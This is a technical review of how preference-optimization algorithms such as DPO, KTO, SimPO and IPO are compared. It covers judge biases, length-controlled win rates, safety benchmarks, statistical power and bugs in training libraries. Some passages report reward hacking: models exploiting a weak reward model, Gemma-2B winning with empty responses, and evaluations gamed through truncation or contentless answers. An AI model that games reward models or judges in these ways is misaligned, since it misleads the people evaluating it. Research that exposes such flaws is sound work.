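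These results support Ivison and colleagues' decision to rank data first, but weaken the case for ranking the algorithm second. Some of PPO's lead over DPO in 2024 may have come from fresh responses rather than the algorithm. Lanchantin and colleagues used a different model and a different reinforcement learning algorithm, so we can't tell from their results how much of the lead fresh responses explain.

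In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) also found a large gap between online and offline training. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, online versions of DPO, KTO and GRPO had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of the offline versions. The researchers closed the gap without fresh responses by changing the offline methods in two ways. They regularly replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the model, and they stopped tokens from contributing to an update once their probability had moved too far from its value under the reference policy. This worked only on data to which the starting model already gave a high average probability per token.

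The names for these procedures vary between papers. *OffSeeker* (2026), which trains research agents, describes its DPO training as offline, although the SFT model generated the training examples. Li and Khashabi call the same arrangement on-policy DPO. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) distinguishes online DPO from training on a batch of on-policy data that the model generated beforehand.

| Study | Name | Author of the responses | Updates to the author |
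|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Offline | Another source | None |
| *OffSeeker* | Offline | The SFT model | None |
| Lanchantin and colleagues | Offline | The starting model | None |
| Li and Khashabi | On-policy | The starting model | None |
| Sun and colleagues | On-policy | The current model | Once per round |
| Lanchantin and colleagues | Online | The current model | Every step |

The reference policy varies too. Liu and colleagues' modified DPO updates it regularly, while Lanchantin and colleagues kept it fixed in some runs and updated it in others. So the same β limits how far the policy moves from the original model in one experiment and from a recent copy of itself in another.

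Averaging all published results for "DPO" therefore makes no sense. Li and Khashabi's on-policy DPO and Lanchantin and colleagues' offline DPO both trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on responses from the starting model, but their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 27.3% and 53.2% respectively. The papers used different prompts, reward models and training lengths, and Lanchantin and colleagues also selected their best checkpoint with the reward model that had labelled the data. Including their online result of 83.1% would also mix in a different procedure. A variant that scored 60% would look excellent or poor depending on which of these three results was used as the baseline.

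### Human, AI and reward-model labels

The ratings used to choose the preferred response can matter as much as the algorithm. UltraFeedback has an overall rating for each response and separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, DPO scored 61.0 when the average of the separate ratings determined the preferred response, and 60.3 when the overall rating did. This 0.7-point difference equals the average gain from replacing DPO with PPO.

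A labeller can also pass on its own biases. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* attributes the wordiness of its on-policy models to a reward model that preferred long responses. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a more serious failure when running online DPO with several labellers. When a weak reward model based on DeBERTa both labelled the training data and judged the results, trained models often won more than 90% of comparisons with the SFT model, yet their average accuracy on standard ability tests could fall by more than 10 points. With Skywork, a stronger reward model, Qwen3-1.7B won only 50% to 60% of comparisons, but losses of ability were generally smaller. A comparison of algorithms that used the DeBERTa model for both training and scoring would therefore favour whichever algorithm best exploited that model's errors.

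The kind of labels may also favour one loss over another. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect DPO to do better on consistent preferences and KTO on noisy or contradictory ones. A group of people can collectively prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A reward model that gives each response a single score always ranks responses consistently, so relabelling human data with one removes some of the contradictions that should favour KTO. This follows from their theory, but confirming it would require training both algorithms on both sets of labels.

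### KTO with and without pairs

KTO is designed for responses individually labeled good or bad, but most comparisons train it on preference pairs, labeling the chosen response good and the rejected one bad. This gives every algorithm the same text, but it excludes the case where KTO should be most useful, in which many responses are unpaired.

Splitting pairs also creates questionable labels. If one pair contains responses of quality 9 and 8 out of 10, and another contains responses of quality 4 and 2, KTO trains the model to treat the 8 as bad and the 4 as good, while DPO trains it only to prefer the better response within each pair. Ethayarajh and colleagues call their own use of this conversion naive and expect a more careful one to work better.

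"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" tested unpaired data by training Mistral 7B on OpenAssistant, a set of volunteer-written conversations, with only one response kept per prompt, which removed 72% of the training data. The model beat the human-written target response in 63.1% of comparisons, compared with 60.0% for DPO on full pairs and 65.2% for KTO on all the responses. The uncertainty on each figure is about 3.7 points, so the test shows that KTO can learn from unpaired data but not that it beats DPO. The labels still came from comparing responses, not from judging each response on its own.

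KTO still worked without 90% of the good examples in Ethayarajh and colleagues' test, but it failed in a test that removed more. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) discarded 99% of the good examples, using Pythia-6.9B and the HH dataset. KTO's win rate was 22.6%, and the model produced repetitive, meaningless text. Raising β tenfold or a hundredfold did not solve the problem. When 99% of the bad examples were discarded instead, the win rate was 48.3%.

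*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) found the same asymmetry in a model that doesn't generate text from left to right, even with weights that balanced the two classes. A plausible reason is that a bad example lowers the probability of one response without determining which responses should become more likely instead.

DPO also has trouble learning from pairs in which the chosen and rejected responses share nearly all their tokens, because most of its gradient cancels. In *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025), the two responses could differ in a single value that the model passed to a software tool. DPO failed on this dataset, which led the researchers to compare it with KTO.

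Computer code comes closer to KTO's intended use, because tests can label each program as passing or failing on its own. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) gave DPO and KTO the same pool of programs. DPO needs one program that passes and one that fails for each prompt, so unlike KTO, it cannot use prompts whose programs all passed or all failed. In one set of results, the two methods were within 0.012 of each other on all seven benchmark scores, which range from 0 to 1, and KTO scored higher on five.

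## Judges, response length and the choice of benchmark

Most comparisons of direct alignment algorithms rely on an LLM judge, because no program can check advice or an essay the way tests check code. The resulting rankings partly reflect the judge's biases.

### How AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard produce a score

AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard both compare a model's answers with a fixed opponent's, prompt by prompt. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes AlpacaEval 2, and *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Arena-Hard. The table shows the 2024 versions.

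| Step | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 805 instructions typical of visitors to a demonstration chatbot | 500 prompts selected from 200,000 on Chatbot Arena |
| Opponent | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4, March 2023 version |
| Judge | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo, which writes its own answer first |
| Order of the two answers | Random | Both orders, so two verdicts per prompt |
| Verdict | Probability that the model's answer is better | Five-point scale between the two answers |
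| Score | Average probability | Win rate from a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the verdicts |

A score of 50% means a model is on par with its opponent. On Arena-Hard, a heavy defeat lowers the score more than a narrow one. Li and colleagues chose the benchmark's prompts to be difficult. They sorted 200,000 candidate prompts into 4,000 topics, and GPT-4 Turbo counted how many of seven qualities, such as specificity and the need for expert knowledge, each prompt had. They discarded prompts with fewer than six of these qualities, then drew two from each of 250 topics.

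Li and colleagues also measured how often each benchmark separated pairs of models drawn from 20 leading ones, meaning that the two models' confidence intervals did not overlap. Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of the pairs, AlpacaEval 2 with its length correction 83.2%, and MT-Bench only 22.6%. Variants trained from one starting model are more alike than those 20 models, so all three benchmarks would probably separate a smaller share of pairs when used to compare algorithms.

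Papers that report scores on the same benchmark may not be measuring the same thing. In their 2026 experiments, Mahadik and colleagues used two open-weight judges instead of GPT-4 Turbo, and on Arena-Hard they compared each DPO model with the SFT model it was trained from. Their scores therefore measure improvement over SFT and cannot be compared with scores against GPT-4.

### Why response length counts twice

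LLM judges tend to favour long answers. Dubois and colleagues asked several models either to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% with the concise prompt and 64.3% with the detailed one. Claude 2.1's win rate rose from 9.2% to 24.4%. Some of the extra detail may have been useful, but a user would not consider the wordier version a much better model.

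The algorithms also differ in how much they lengthen answers. In Meng and colleagues' experiments with the Mistral SFT model, the average AlpacaEval answer grew from 914 characters to 1,144 after KTO, 1,477 after DPO and 1,868 after SimPO. CPO, whose loss uses total log-probabilities without a reference policy, produced the longest answers in three of the four main set-ups and the second longest in the fourth.

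However, the loss alone doesn't determine answer length. SimPO doubled the length of the Mistral SFT model's answers but shortened the Llama-3 chat model's from 1,920 characters to 1,825. Removing SimPO's division by length made the Mistral SFT model's AlpacaEval answers 26% longer and the Mistral chat model's 6% shorter.

### The length-controlled win rate

AlpacaEval 2's correction estimates what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the opponent's. It starts with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict on each prompt $x$:

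$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The subscripts $m$ and $b$ stand for the model and its opponent, and $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is the difference in their general quality. $\Delta$ is the model's answer length minus the opponent's, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\phi_m$ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model. The tanh function gives extra length diminishing returns. A lead of one standard deviation contributes $0.76\,\phi_m$, and a lead of two contributes $0.96\,\phi_m$. The last term accounts for the difficulty of each prompt, $\gamma_x$.

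Dubois and colleagues estimated the difficulties once, from all the models on the leaderboard. For each model, the procedure then fits the other coefficients to the verdicts on its 805 answers. Because each fit is separate, adding a model leaves earlier scores unchanged. Finally, the procedure sets the length term to zero and averages the predictions:

$$\text{LC win rate} = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\Big]$$

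Suppose the quality and difficulty terms add up to −0.6 on some prompt, $\phi_m = 1$, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the opponent's. The regression predicts a win with probability $\sigma(-0.6 + 0.76)$, or 54%. Without the length term, the prediction is $\sigma(-0.6)$, or 35%.

A developer could exploit this correction by cutting all but the best answers to a few characters, so that the regression attributes the losses to length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the corrected win rate was 25.9%. They added a penalty that keeps $\phi_m$ small, which lowered the corrected win rate to 12.2%.

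The correction greatly reduced the effect of the instructions about detail, with GPT-4 Turbo's scores ranging only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but that improvement is less certain because the comparison covered 38 models and had a p-value of 0.07.

Length-controlled win rates remain somewhat sensitive to length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one Llama-3 model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% depending on the answer length the researchers requested. This range is about as large as SimPO's biggest lead over DPO in Meng and colleagues' main set-ups. In the Interconnects newsletter post *RLHF roundup*, one of the researchers behind Ivison and colleagues' study describes its PPO-trained models as "extremely yappy" despite their high length-controlled scores.

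GPT-4 Turbo's answers average 2,049 characters, so the correction usually raises the scores of models that write shorter answers and lowers those of models that write longer ones. Meng and colleagues argued that SimPO barely exploits length because its length-controlled win rate is higher than its raw win rate. But SimPO can make a model's answers much longer and still leave them shorter than GPT-4 Turbo's, as it did with the Mistral SFT model. The corrected score also was not always higher, although they state that it was. With the Mistral chat model it was 32.1%, against 34.8% raw.

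### Rankings before and after the correction

The table shows all nine algorithms that Meng and colleagues applied to the Mistral chat model. RRHF is an older ranking loss that, like SLiC, includes an imitation term. Lengths are in characters, and the other columns are percentages.

| Algorithm | Length on AlpacaEval 2 | Raw win rate | LC win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 2,193 | 34.8 | 32.1 | 21.0 |
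| CPO | 3,245 | 28.8 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| DPO | 1,808 | 24.9 | 26.8 | 16.3 |
| ORPO | 2,022 | 24.9 | 24.5 | 20.8 |
| RRHF | 1,927 | 24.8 | 25.3 | 18.1 |
| SLiC | 2,088 | 24.6 | 24.1 | 18.9 |
| R-DPO | 1,784 | 24.5 | 27.3 | 16.1 |
| KTO | 1,901 | 23.6 | 24.5 | 17.9 |
| IPO | 2,024 | 20.3 | 20.3 | 16.2 |

CPO ranks second on raw win rate, eighth on length-corrected win rate and first on Arena-Hard. R-DPO, the variant designed to limit length, ranks seventh, second and last on the same measures. Many neighbouring scores are too close to separate, given the sampling error of a win rate, but the gaps between these two methods are larger. CPO leads R-DPO by 4.3 points on raw win rate and trails it by 3.5 after the length correction.

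Meng and colleagues suggest that Arena-Hard, which has no length correction, may favour CPO's long answers. Length can't fully explain CPO's score, because IPO's Arena-Hard answers were nearly as long and scored 6.4 points lower.

SimPO's lead over DPO can depend on the correction for length. When Meng and colleagues relabelled the Llama-3 chat model's training responses with a stronger reward model, both algorithms had a raw win rate of 47.5%, but the length-controlled rates were 53.7% for SimPO and 48.2% for DPO. SimPO's answers were about 11% shorter, so whether it was better in this experiment depends on whether shorter answers deserve credit when raw win rates are equal.

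Zhao and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the same chat model and added a second judge, Llama-3-70B. These are their results after one epoch:

| Algorithm | Length | GPT-4 Turbo, raw | GPT-4 Turbo, LC | Llama-3-70B, raw | Llama-3-70B, LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 1,730 | 41.2 | 48.0 | 54.2 | 61.9 |
| DPO | 1,989 | 37.4 | 38.0 | 54.0 | 55.5 |
| CPO | 2,155 | 34.9 | 31.9 | 54.8 | 53.3 |
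| IPO | 1,956 | 34.5 | 34.8 | 50.9 | 52.7 |
| KTO | 1,876 | 33.2 | 35.6 | 51.7 | 55.9 |
| ORPO | 1,914 | 22.6 | 22.9 | 45.9 | 48.4 |

On AlpacaEval 2, SimPO leads DPO by 0.2 to 10 points, depending on the judge and the correction. CPO ranks narrowly first with the Llama judge's raw verdicts and fifth with GPT-4 Turbo's corrected ones. ORPO is last in every column.

The corrected ranking suits readers who regard extra length as padding, but it can undervalue an algorithm whose answers are longer because they contain more information. Reporting both win rates and the average response length, as these two papers do, lets readers decide which ranking to use.

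### Style, formatting and related models

Length is only one of the features that can sway a judge. Li and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct different instructions about presentation. Its Arena-Hard score was 44.5 with no extra instruction, 53.5 when they asked for more detail, and 37.5 when they told it to avoid Markdown formatting such as headings, bold text and lists.

They then added the answer's length and its use of headings, bold text and lists to the Bradley-Terry model. With this style control, the detailed version scored 39.8, slightly below the standard version's 41.7. But the version told to use Markdown fell from 44.9 to 34.9. Either the instruction made its answers worse or the control overcorrected for style. AlpacaEval 2's correction has no terms for formatting.

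Factual errors may lower a model's score less than an unwelcome tone does. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) altered the answers of a DPO-trained Llama-3 model and had GPT-4o-mini judge them on Arena-Hard. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the score by 13%. Compressing the answers, with instructions to keep every factual claim, lowered it by 63%, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%. The comparison is a little uneven because the sarcasm affected each whole answer, while the error affected only part of it.

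Feuer and colleagues also asked four judges to rate correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict. Across models, the style ratings correlated with the overall scores at 0.999, and the conciseness ratings at only 0.11. This is weaker evidence of bias than the altered answers, because a judge that likes an answer overall may also rate its style generously.

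Judges can also favour their own output. Dubois and colleagues found that Mistral Large gave its own answers a win rate of 45.5%, while GPT-4 Turbo gave those answers 32.7% and Claude 3 Opus gave them 28.2%. Mistral Large also gave other models higher win rates than the other judges did, so self-preference explains only part of the gap, and all three judges ranked the five tested models in the same order. This bias should largely cancel out in comparisons between variants trained from the same starting model. It could still help an algorithm that fits GPT-4's preferences more closely, since GPT-4 also rated the responses in UltraFeedback.

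Judges that are about equally accurate on single answers can still rank models differently. Zhao and colleagues cite figures showing that GPT-4 Turbo agrees with human verdicts 68.5% of the time and Llama-3-70B 67.5%. But when Li and colleagues compared judges' rankings of models on Arena-Hard with the ranking from human votes, the rank correlation was 0.93 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.71 for Llama-3-70B. Combining GPT-4 Turbo with Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 0.97. Newer judges may differ less, since the two that Mahadik and colleagues used agreed closely on all but the smallest model.

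Researchers have also shown that a fixed response with no useful content can score highly on benchmarks of this kind. Human votes are a useful check, but they rarely cover the comparison a reader needs. Meng and colleagues submitted their best SimPO model, based on Gemma-2 9B, to Chatbot Arena, where it ranked 25th and the original Gemma model ranked 36th. They did not submit the DPO version, so the votes confirm an improvement over the original model but cannot be used to compare SimPO with DPO.

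### Tests with a correct answer

GSM8K, which needs no judge, can nearly reverse a ranking based on conversation. Among the nine algorithms that Meng and colleagues trained from the Llama-3 chat model, the rank correlation between length-controlled win rate and GSM8K accuracy is −0.85. SimPO, R-DPO and DPO had the three highest win rates but the three lowest GSM8K scores. The four losses with an imitation term (CPO, SLiC, RRHF and ORPO) took the top four places on GSM8K and the bottom four on win rate.

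Two further experiments suggest this is a real trade-off for Llama-3. Adding an imitation term to SimPO raised GSM8K accuracy from 55.7% to 64.1% but lowered the length-controlled win rate from 53.7% to 41.4%. Doubling SimPO's learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ raised the win rate from 44.6% to 53.7%, while accuracy on a version of GSM8K without worked examples fell from 77.0% to 57.4%. With Gemma-2, no learning rate that Meng and colleagues tried caused a comparable drop in accuracy.

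A GSM8K score also depends on how the test program finds the answer in the model's text. The dataset's solutions end with four hash signs and the final number, and the worked examples in the prompt usually show this format. Strict extraction accepts only a number after that marker, while flexible extraction takes the last number in the response.

If the correct answer is 36 and a model ends with "so she earns $36", flexible extraction marks it correct and strict extraction marks it wrong. If the model gives 36 after the marker and then adds "I checked this in 2 ways", strict extraction finds 36 and flexible extraction finds 2. Strict scores therefore depend on both reasoning and following the format, and flexible scores can be wrong when a model keeps writing after its answer. Preference training can change how a model ends its answers without changing its arithmetic, so an algorithm may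 appear to weaken a model's mathematical ability when it has only changed the format. A large gap between the two scores is a sign of this.

The rest of the test procedure also affects the results. Meng and colleagues report that the Llama-3 chat model solved 68.7% of the GSM8K problems with five worked examples and 78.5% without them. After SimPO training with the stronger reward model's labels, it solved 55.7% and 57.4%, so the apparent loss was 13 points with the examples and 21 without. They list a mismatch in chat templates, the markup that separates the user's text from the model's, among the possible reasons why preference training lowers GSM8K scores.

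### Safety properties that the usual benchmarks omit

AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and GSM8K do not measure whether a model refuses harmful requests or also refuses harmless ones. When Feuer and colleagues had a judge rate safety on Arena-Hard's mostly technical prompts, it gave most models nearly identical ratings. They therefore combined 19 existing tests with known answers into SOS-Bench, which has 152,380 questions on world knowledge, instruction following and safety. The table shows their results for Llama-3 8B after SFT on UltraChat and preference training on UltraFeedback.

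| Preference training | Instruction following | World knowledge | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 23.2 | 47.9 | 4.4 |
| ORPO | 42.9 | 23.6 | 43.1 | 11.5 |
| KTO | 42.4 | 22.1 | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| R-DPO | 39.6 | 21.7 | 47.4 | 13.6 |
| DPO | 39.4 | 21.4 | 46.8 | 13.8 |
| IPO | 38.6 | 21.3 | 48.5 | 15.7 |

IPO ranks first on Arena-Hard and safety but last on instruction following and knowledge. ORPO ranks first on instruction following and knowledge but last on safety, where it scores almost five points below the SFT model. That loss is far larger than the margin of error of 0.3 points. ORPO's gain of 0.4 points over the SFT model in knowledge is within the margin of 0.5, and no algorithm's change from the SFT model in instruction following exceeds the margin of about 3.5 points. DPO's rank on safety is unclear because another table in the paper gives it 48.5, level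 with IPO.

The safety score's small margin of error is consistent with an average that counts every question equally, which would make the largest tests dominate. BBQ, which tests for social bias, supplies about 45% of the safety questions. XSTest, which checks for wrongful refusals, supplies 0.3%, so a model could refuse far more harmless requests without visibly changing the total. Another component, WMDP, counts wrong answers about hazardous science as safe, so a model can score higher by losing knowledge.

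Truthfulness gets somewhat more attention, usually through TruthfulQA. In Meng and colleagues' tests, the Mistral SFT model's score rose from 40.4% to 50.7% with SimPO and to 56.6% with KTO. But TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, not whether it invents facts in a long answer, and a judge that takes off only 13% for a false statement in every answer doesn't test that adequately either. The eleven benchmarks in Mahadik and colleagues' 2026 study include TruthfulQA but no test of harmlessness or refusals, so the results cannot show whether the DPO settings that are best for conversation also make a model less safe.

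## Sampling error, random seeds and software faults

Two equally good algorithms can get different scores. The test prompts may happen to suit one of them, the judge may make mistakes, or one training run may turn out better by chance. Statistical formulas give the likely size of such differences, but only if the code computes the loss that the paper describes.

### The standard error of a win rate

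The prompts in a benchmark are a sample of what users might ask, and a different sample would give a slightly different win rate. The standard error (SE) measures the typical size of this variation. For a win rate $p$ on $n$ independent prompts, it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score. When researchers test two models on separate sets of prompts, the two variances add, so the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 times that of a single score. The table gives values in percentage points for scores near 50%.

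| Prompts | Used in | SE of one score | SE of a difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Google's comparison of 17 algorithms | 3.5 | 5.0 | 9.8 |
| 500 | Arena-Hard | 2.2 | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| 805 | AlpacaEval 2 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| 1,319 | GSM8K | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.8 |

These values are approximate for benchmarks that don't score each answer as a win or loss, such as AlpacaEval 2, which averages probabilities. Standard errors are smaller for scores far from 50%. In Meng and colleagues' experiments with the Mistral SFT model, SimPO's 6.4-point lead over DPO was more than three standard errors. DPO's leads over KTO (2.0 points) and ORPO (0.4 points) were 1.2 and 0.2 standard errors, so these scores don't establish an order among DPO, KTO and ORPO.

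Most comparisons use the same prompts for every model, which allows a more precise calculation. Only prompts on which the two models get different verdicts affect the difference. If model A alone beats the opponent on a share $b$ of the prompts, and model B alone on a share $c$, then

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose that on 805 prompts models A and B both win 35% of the time, only A wins 17%, only B wins 13%, and neither wins the rest. A's win rate is 52% and B's is 48%. Treating the scores as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 points for the difference, so the 4-point difference is not significant. The paired standard error is 1.9 points, which makes it just significant. The paired calculation requires the verdict on each prompt, so a reader who has only the two win rates can't do it.

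### A judge that is right 70% of the time

A judge's random mistakes pull every win rate towards 50%. Suppose a model's answer is truly better on a share $p$ of the prompts, and the judge identifies the better answer with probability $a$, whichever model wrote it. The model can win a comparison because it is better and the judge is right, or because it is worse and the judge is wrong. The measured win rate is therefore

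$$q = a\,p + (1-a)(1-p) = (1-a) + (2a-1)\,p$$

With $a = 0.7$, this becomes $q = 0.3 + 0.4p$. A true win rate of 60% appears as 54%, and a model that is better on every prompt wins only 70% of comparisons. A true difference of 10 points between two algorithms shrinks to 4.

In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, the Google comparison in the table, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) estimated that their judge, a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, was 70% accurate. They compared each trained model with the SFT model on 200 prompts, a number they chose to give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, but that chance depends on the size of the difference. With 200 prompts, a model needs an expected measured win rate of about 60% to have an 80% chance of differing significantly from 50%. With this judge, a measured 60% corresponds to a true win rate of 75%.

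Solving the equation for $p$ gives $p = (q - 0.3)/0.4$. This corrects the average but also divides the standard error by 0.4, which raises it from 3.5 points to 8.8. Near 50%, 200 verdicts from this judge contain about as much information as 32 from a perfect one.

The correction assumes symmetric errors, and a preference for long answers breaks this assumption. Suppose the judge recognises 80% of the wordier model's true wins but only 60% of the other model's. If the models are equally good, the judge is right 70% of the time, but the wordier model wins 60% of the comparisons instead of 50%. More prompts would narrow the confidence interval around 60% without removing the bias.

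Oh and colleagues report an extreme case in which Gemma-2B learned to return empty responses during online DPO. After 500 steps, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the model's win rate against the SFT model was above 70% when measured with Beaver-7B, the reward model that had also labelled its training data.

### Prompts, judges and training seeds

Developers often calculate the confidence interval for a benchmark score by bootstrapping. They randomly draw a new set of verdicts from the recorded ones, with replacement, recompute the score, and repeat this many times to see how much it varies. The trained model and the judge stay the same throughout, so the interval estimates how much the score would change with other prompts. It includes the judge's random errors, which vary from prompt to prompt, but not how the score would change with another judge or a second training run.

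In offline training, the seed mainly determines the order of the data. In online training, it also affects which responses the model writes and learns from. If researchers train $k$ models with different seeds and test all of them on the same $n$ prompts, the variance of the average score is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{k}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is the standard deviation of the verdicts, about 50 points for a win rate near 50%, and $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the standard deviation of true scores across training runs. With 805 prompts and a seed standard deviation of 2 points, one run has a total standard error of 2.7 points, compared with the 1.8 that bootstrapping would give. Training five models reduces the total to 2.0, while testing one model on ten times as many prompts reduces it only to 2.1. Neither more training runs nor more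 prompts would reduce a judge's bias.

Results vary much more between seeds in some experiments than in others. Oh and colleagues ran online DPO with three seeds per setting. In their harmlessness tests with two strong judges, Skywork and GPT-5-mini, the standard deviation of the win rate was between 1.0 and 5.2 points. With the weak DeBERTa judge and randomly chosen training pairs, Llama-3.2-3B had an average win rate of 73.7% and a standard deviation of 38.7 points. Two runs at 96% and one at 29% would give these figures, so a single run would probably have shown either a very high or a very low win rate. When the researchers instead selected pairs based on the model's uncertainty, the standard deviation was 0.3 points. They attribute the large standard deviations to individual runs that collapsed.

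### Power and multiple comparisons

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. Let $\delta$ be the true difference between two algorithms and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of scores between runs. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance threshold, each algorithm needs about

$$k \approx 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2 \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

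runs. The 1.96 comes from the threshold and the 0.84 from the desired power. If a variant improves on DPO by 2 points and runs vary by 2 points, the formula gives 16 runs of each, and the exact calculation for small samples gives 17. With five runs of each, the power is only 29%, so most such experiments would miss a genuine improvement.

Testing many variants raises the risk of finding a difference that isn't real. With a 5% significance threshold, each variant that is no different from DPO has a 5% chance of looking different. Among $m$ independent tests of such variants, the chance of at least one false finding is $1 - 0.95^m$, or 64% for 20 tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. This keeps the overall chance at or below 5% even when the tests are related, as they are when every variant is compared with the same DPO runs.

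The correction makes real improvements harder to find. Suppose a team tests ten variants, of which nine are identical to DPO and one is 2 points better, with runs that again vary by 2 points. Treating the tests as independent gives these probabilities:

| Significance threshold | At least one false finding | Real improvement found, 5 runs each | Real improvement found, 17 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
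| 5% | 37% | 29% | 81% |
| 0.5% (Bonferroni) | 4% | 6% | 47% |

With five runs and the correction, the team will probably report no significant differences, even though one variant is better. A result that isn't significant is evidence that the variants perform about equally well only if the confidence interval excludes differences large enough to matter.

In the 20-variant experiment with the OXRL training framework, Li ran each variant with five seeds and corrected for 19 tests, which lowers the significance threshold to 0.26%. Li reports 80% power to detect a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, but the standard calculation gives about 20% before the correction and about 2% after it. Reaching 80% power would take 26 runs of each variant, even without the correction.

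### IPO in Hugging Face's comparison

Hugging Face, which maintains the widely used training library TRL, published an early comparison of DPO, IPO and KTO in January 2024. Its recipe, *Comparing Preference Alignment Algorithms*, covers two models: an SFT version of Zephyr trained on UltraFeedback, and OpenHermes-2.5 trained on data from OpenOrca. For each model and loss, the script launches one run at each of ten β values, from 0.01 to 0.9, with a fixed learning rate. That makes 60 runs, with no repeats to measure seed variation.

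The first results for IPO were unreliable because of a fault in TRL. By the usual account, the code summed the log-probabilities of a response's tokens instead of averaging them, and IPO's place in the ranking changed after the correction. The release notes, Hugging Face's *DPO important fixes*, confirm that the developers repaired the IPO loss and then obtained "consistent results" in new experiments, but the notes don't describe the fault. In March 2024, Argilla's *RLHF and alternatives* still advised readers to use TRL's development version for IPO because of a "discrepancy". It reported that Hugging Face's MT-Bench results favoured IPO for Zephyr but not for OpenHermes.

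Averaging token log-probabilities instead of summing them changes IPO drastically, because its loss has a fixed target of $\frac{1}{2\beta}$. The table shows each version's target for the total margin between two 200-token responses.

| β | Target with sums | Target with averages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 111 |

The two columns don't overlap, so for responses of this length, no β in Hugging Face's search would have given the summed version the same target margin as the averaged one. During training with β = 0.1, the summed version can reach its target after a small change in each token's probability, whereas the averaged version needs the probability of a typical token in the chosen response to rise 148-fold relative to that of one in the rejected response. A model is unlikely to get near that, so the averaged loss probably keeps widening the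 margin throughout training, and the stopping point that distinguishes IPO from DPO rarely matters.

Programmers could easily make this mistake. Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) point out in *Averaging Log-Likelihoods in Direct Alignment* that SFT code typically averages its loss over tokens, while direct alignment losses use the log-likelihood of the whole response. TRL's code, as the programming blog Clay-Atlas reproduced it on 2 January 2024, offered DPO, IPO, KTO and the hinge loss as options in a single function, although the losses may need their inputs in different forms.

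The original IPO paper doesn't show which version is better. Its formula uses the total log-probability, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested it only on problems in which each response was a single choice, so the total and the average were the same. Li's formula for IPO also uses totals. If the OXRL code follows that formula, its IPO and TRL's averaged version are different algorithms, even though they share a name and accept the same β.

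### Other differences between libraries

Faults can spread when developers copy code. PyTorch developers based the DPO loss in their fine-tuning library on TRL's, including its IPO option. Two libraries can therefore give the same result without independently confirming it.

Some faults affect only certain models or algorithms. Hugging Face developers found that TRL's training code for KTO, ORPO, CPO and BCO had set the weight of an auxiliary loss to zero. This loss trains mixture-of-experts models, which process each token with only some of their parts, to use those parts evenly. The fault would not have affected a comparison on an ordinary model.

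Libraries can also lack the loss that a published model was trained with. In March 2026, the contributor BrownianNotion (2026) proposed adding length-normalised DPO to TRL because the developers of the Tulu 3 and OLMo models had used it. An earlier request had led to no change. Anyone who tried to reproduce those models with TRL's standard DPO was therefore minimising a different loss. In a discussion the next month, BrownianNotion wrote that Axolotl, a training tool that uses TRL, appeared to offer only standard DPO and IPO because it didn't pass any other choice of loss to TRL.

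In a well-known precedent from reinforcement learning, *Implementation Matters in Deep RL* traced most of PPO's gain in reward over an older algorithm, TRPO, to code details that earlier papers had treated as minor or left out.

### Training runs that ignored their seeds

Li planned to measure seed variation in OXRL by training each algorithm several times, but most of the repeated runs were identical. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with DPO solved exactly 51.18% of the GSM8K problems with each of three seeds.

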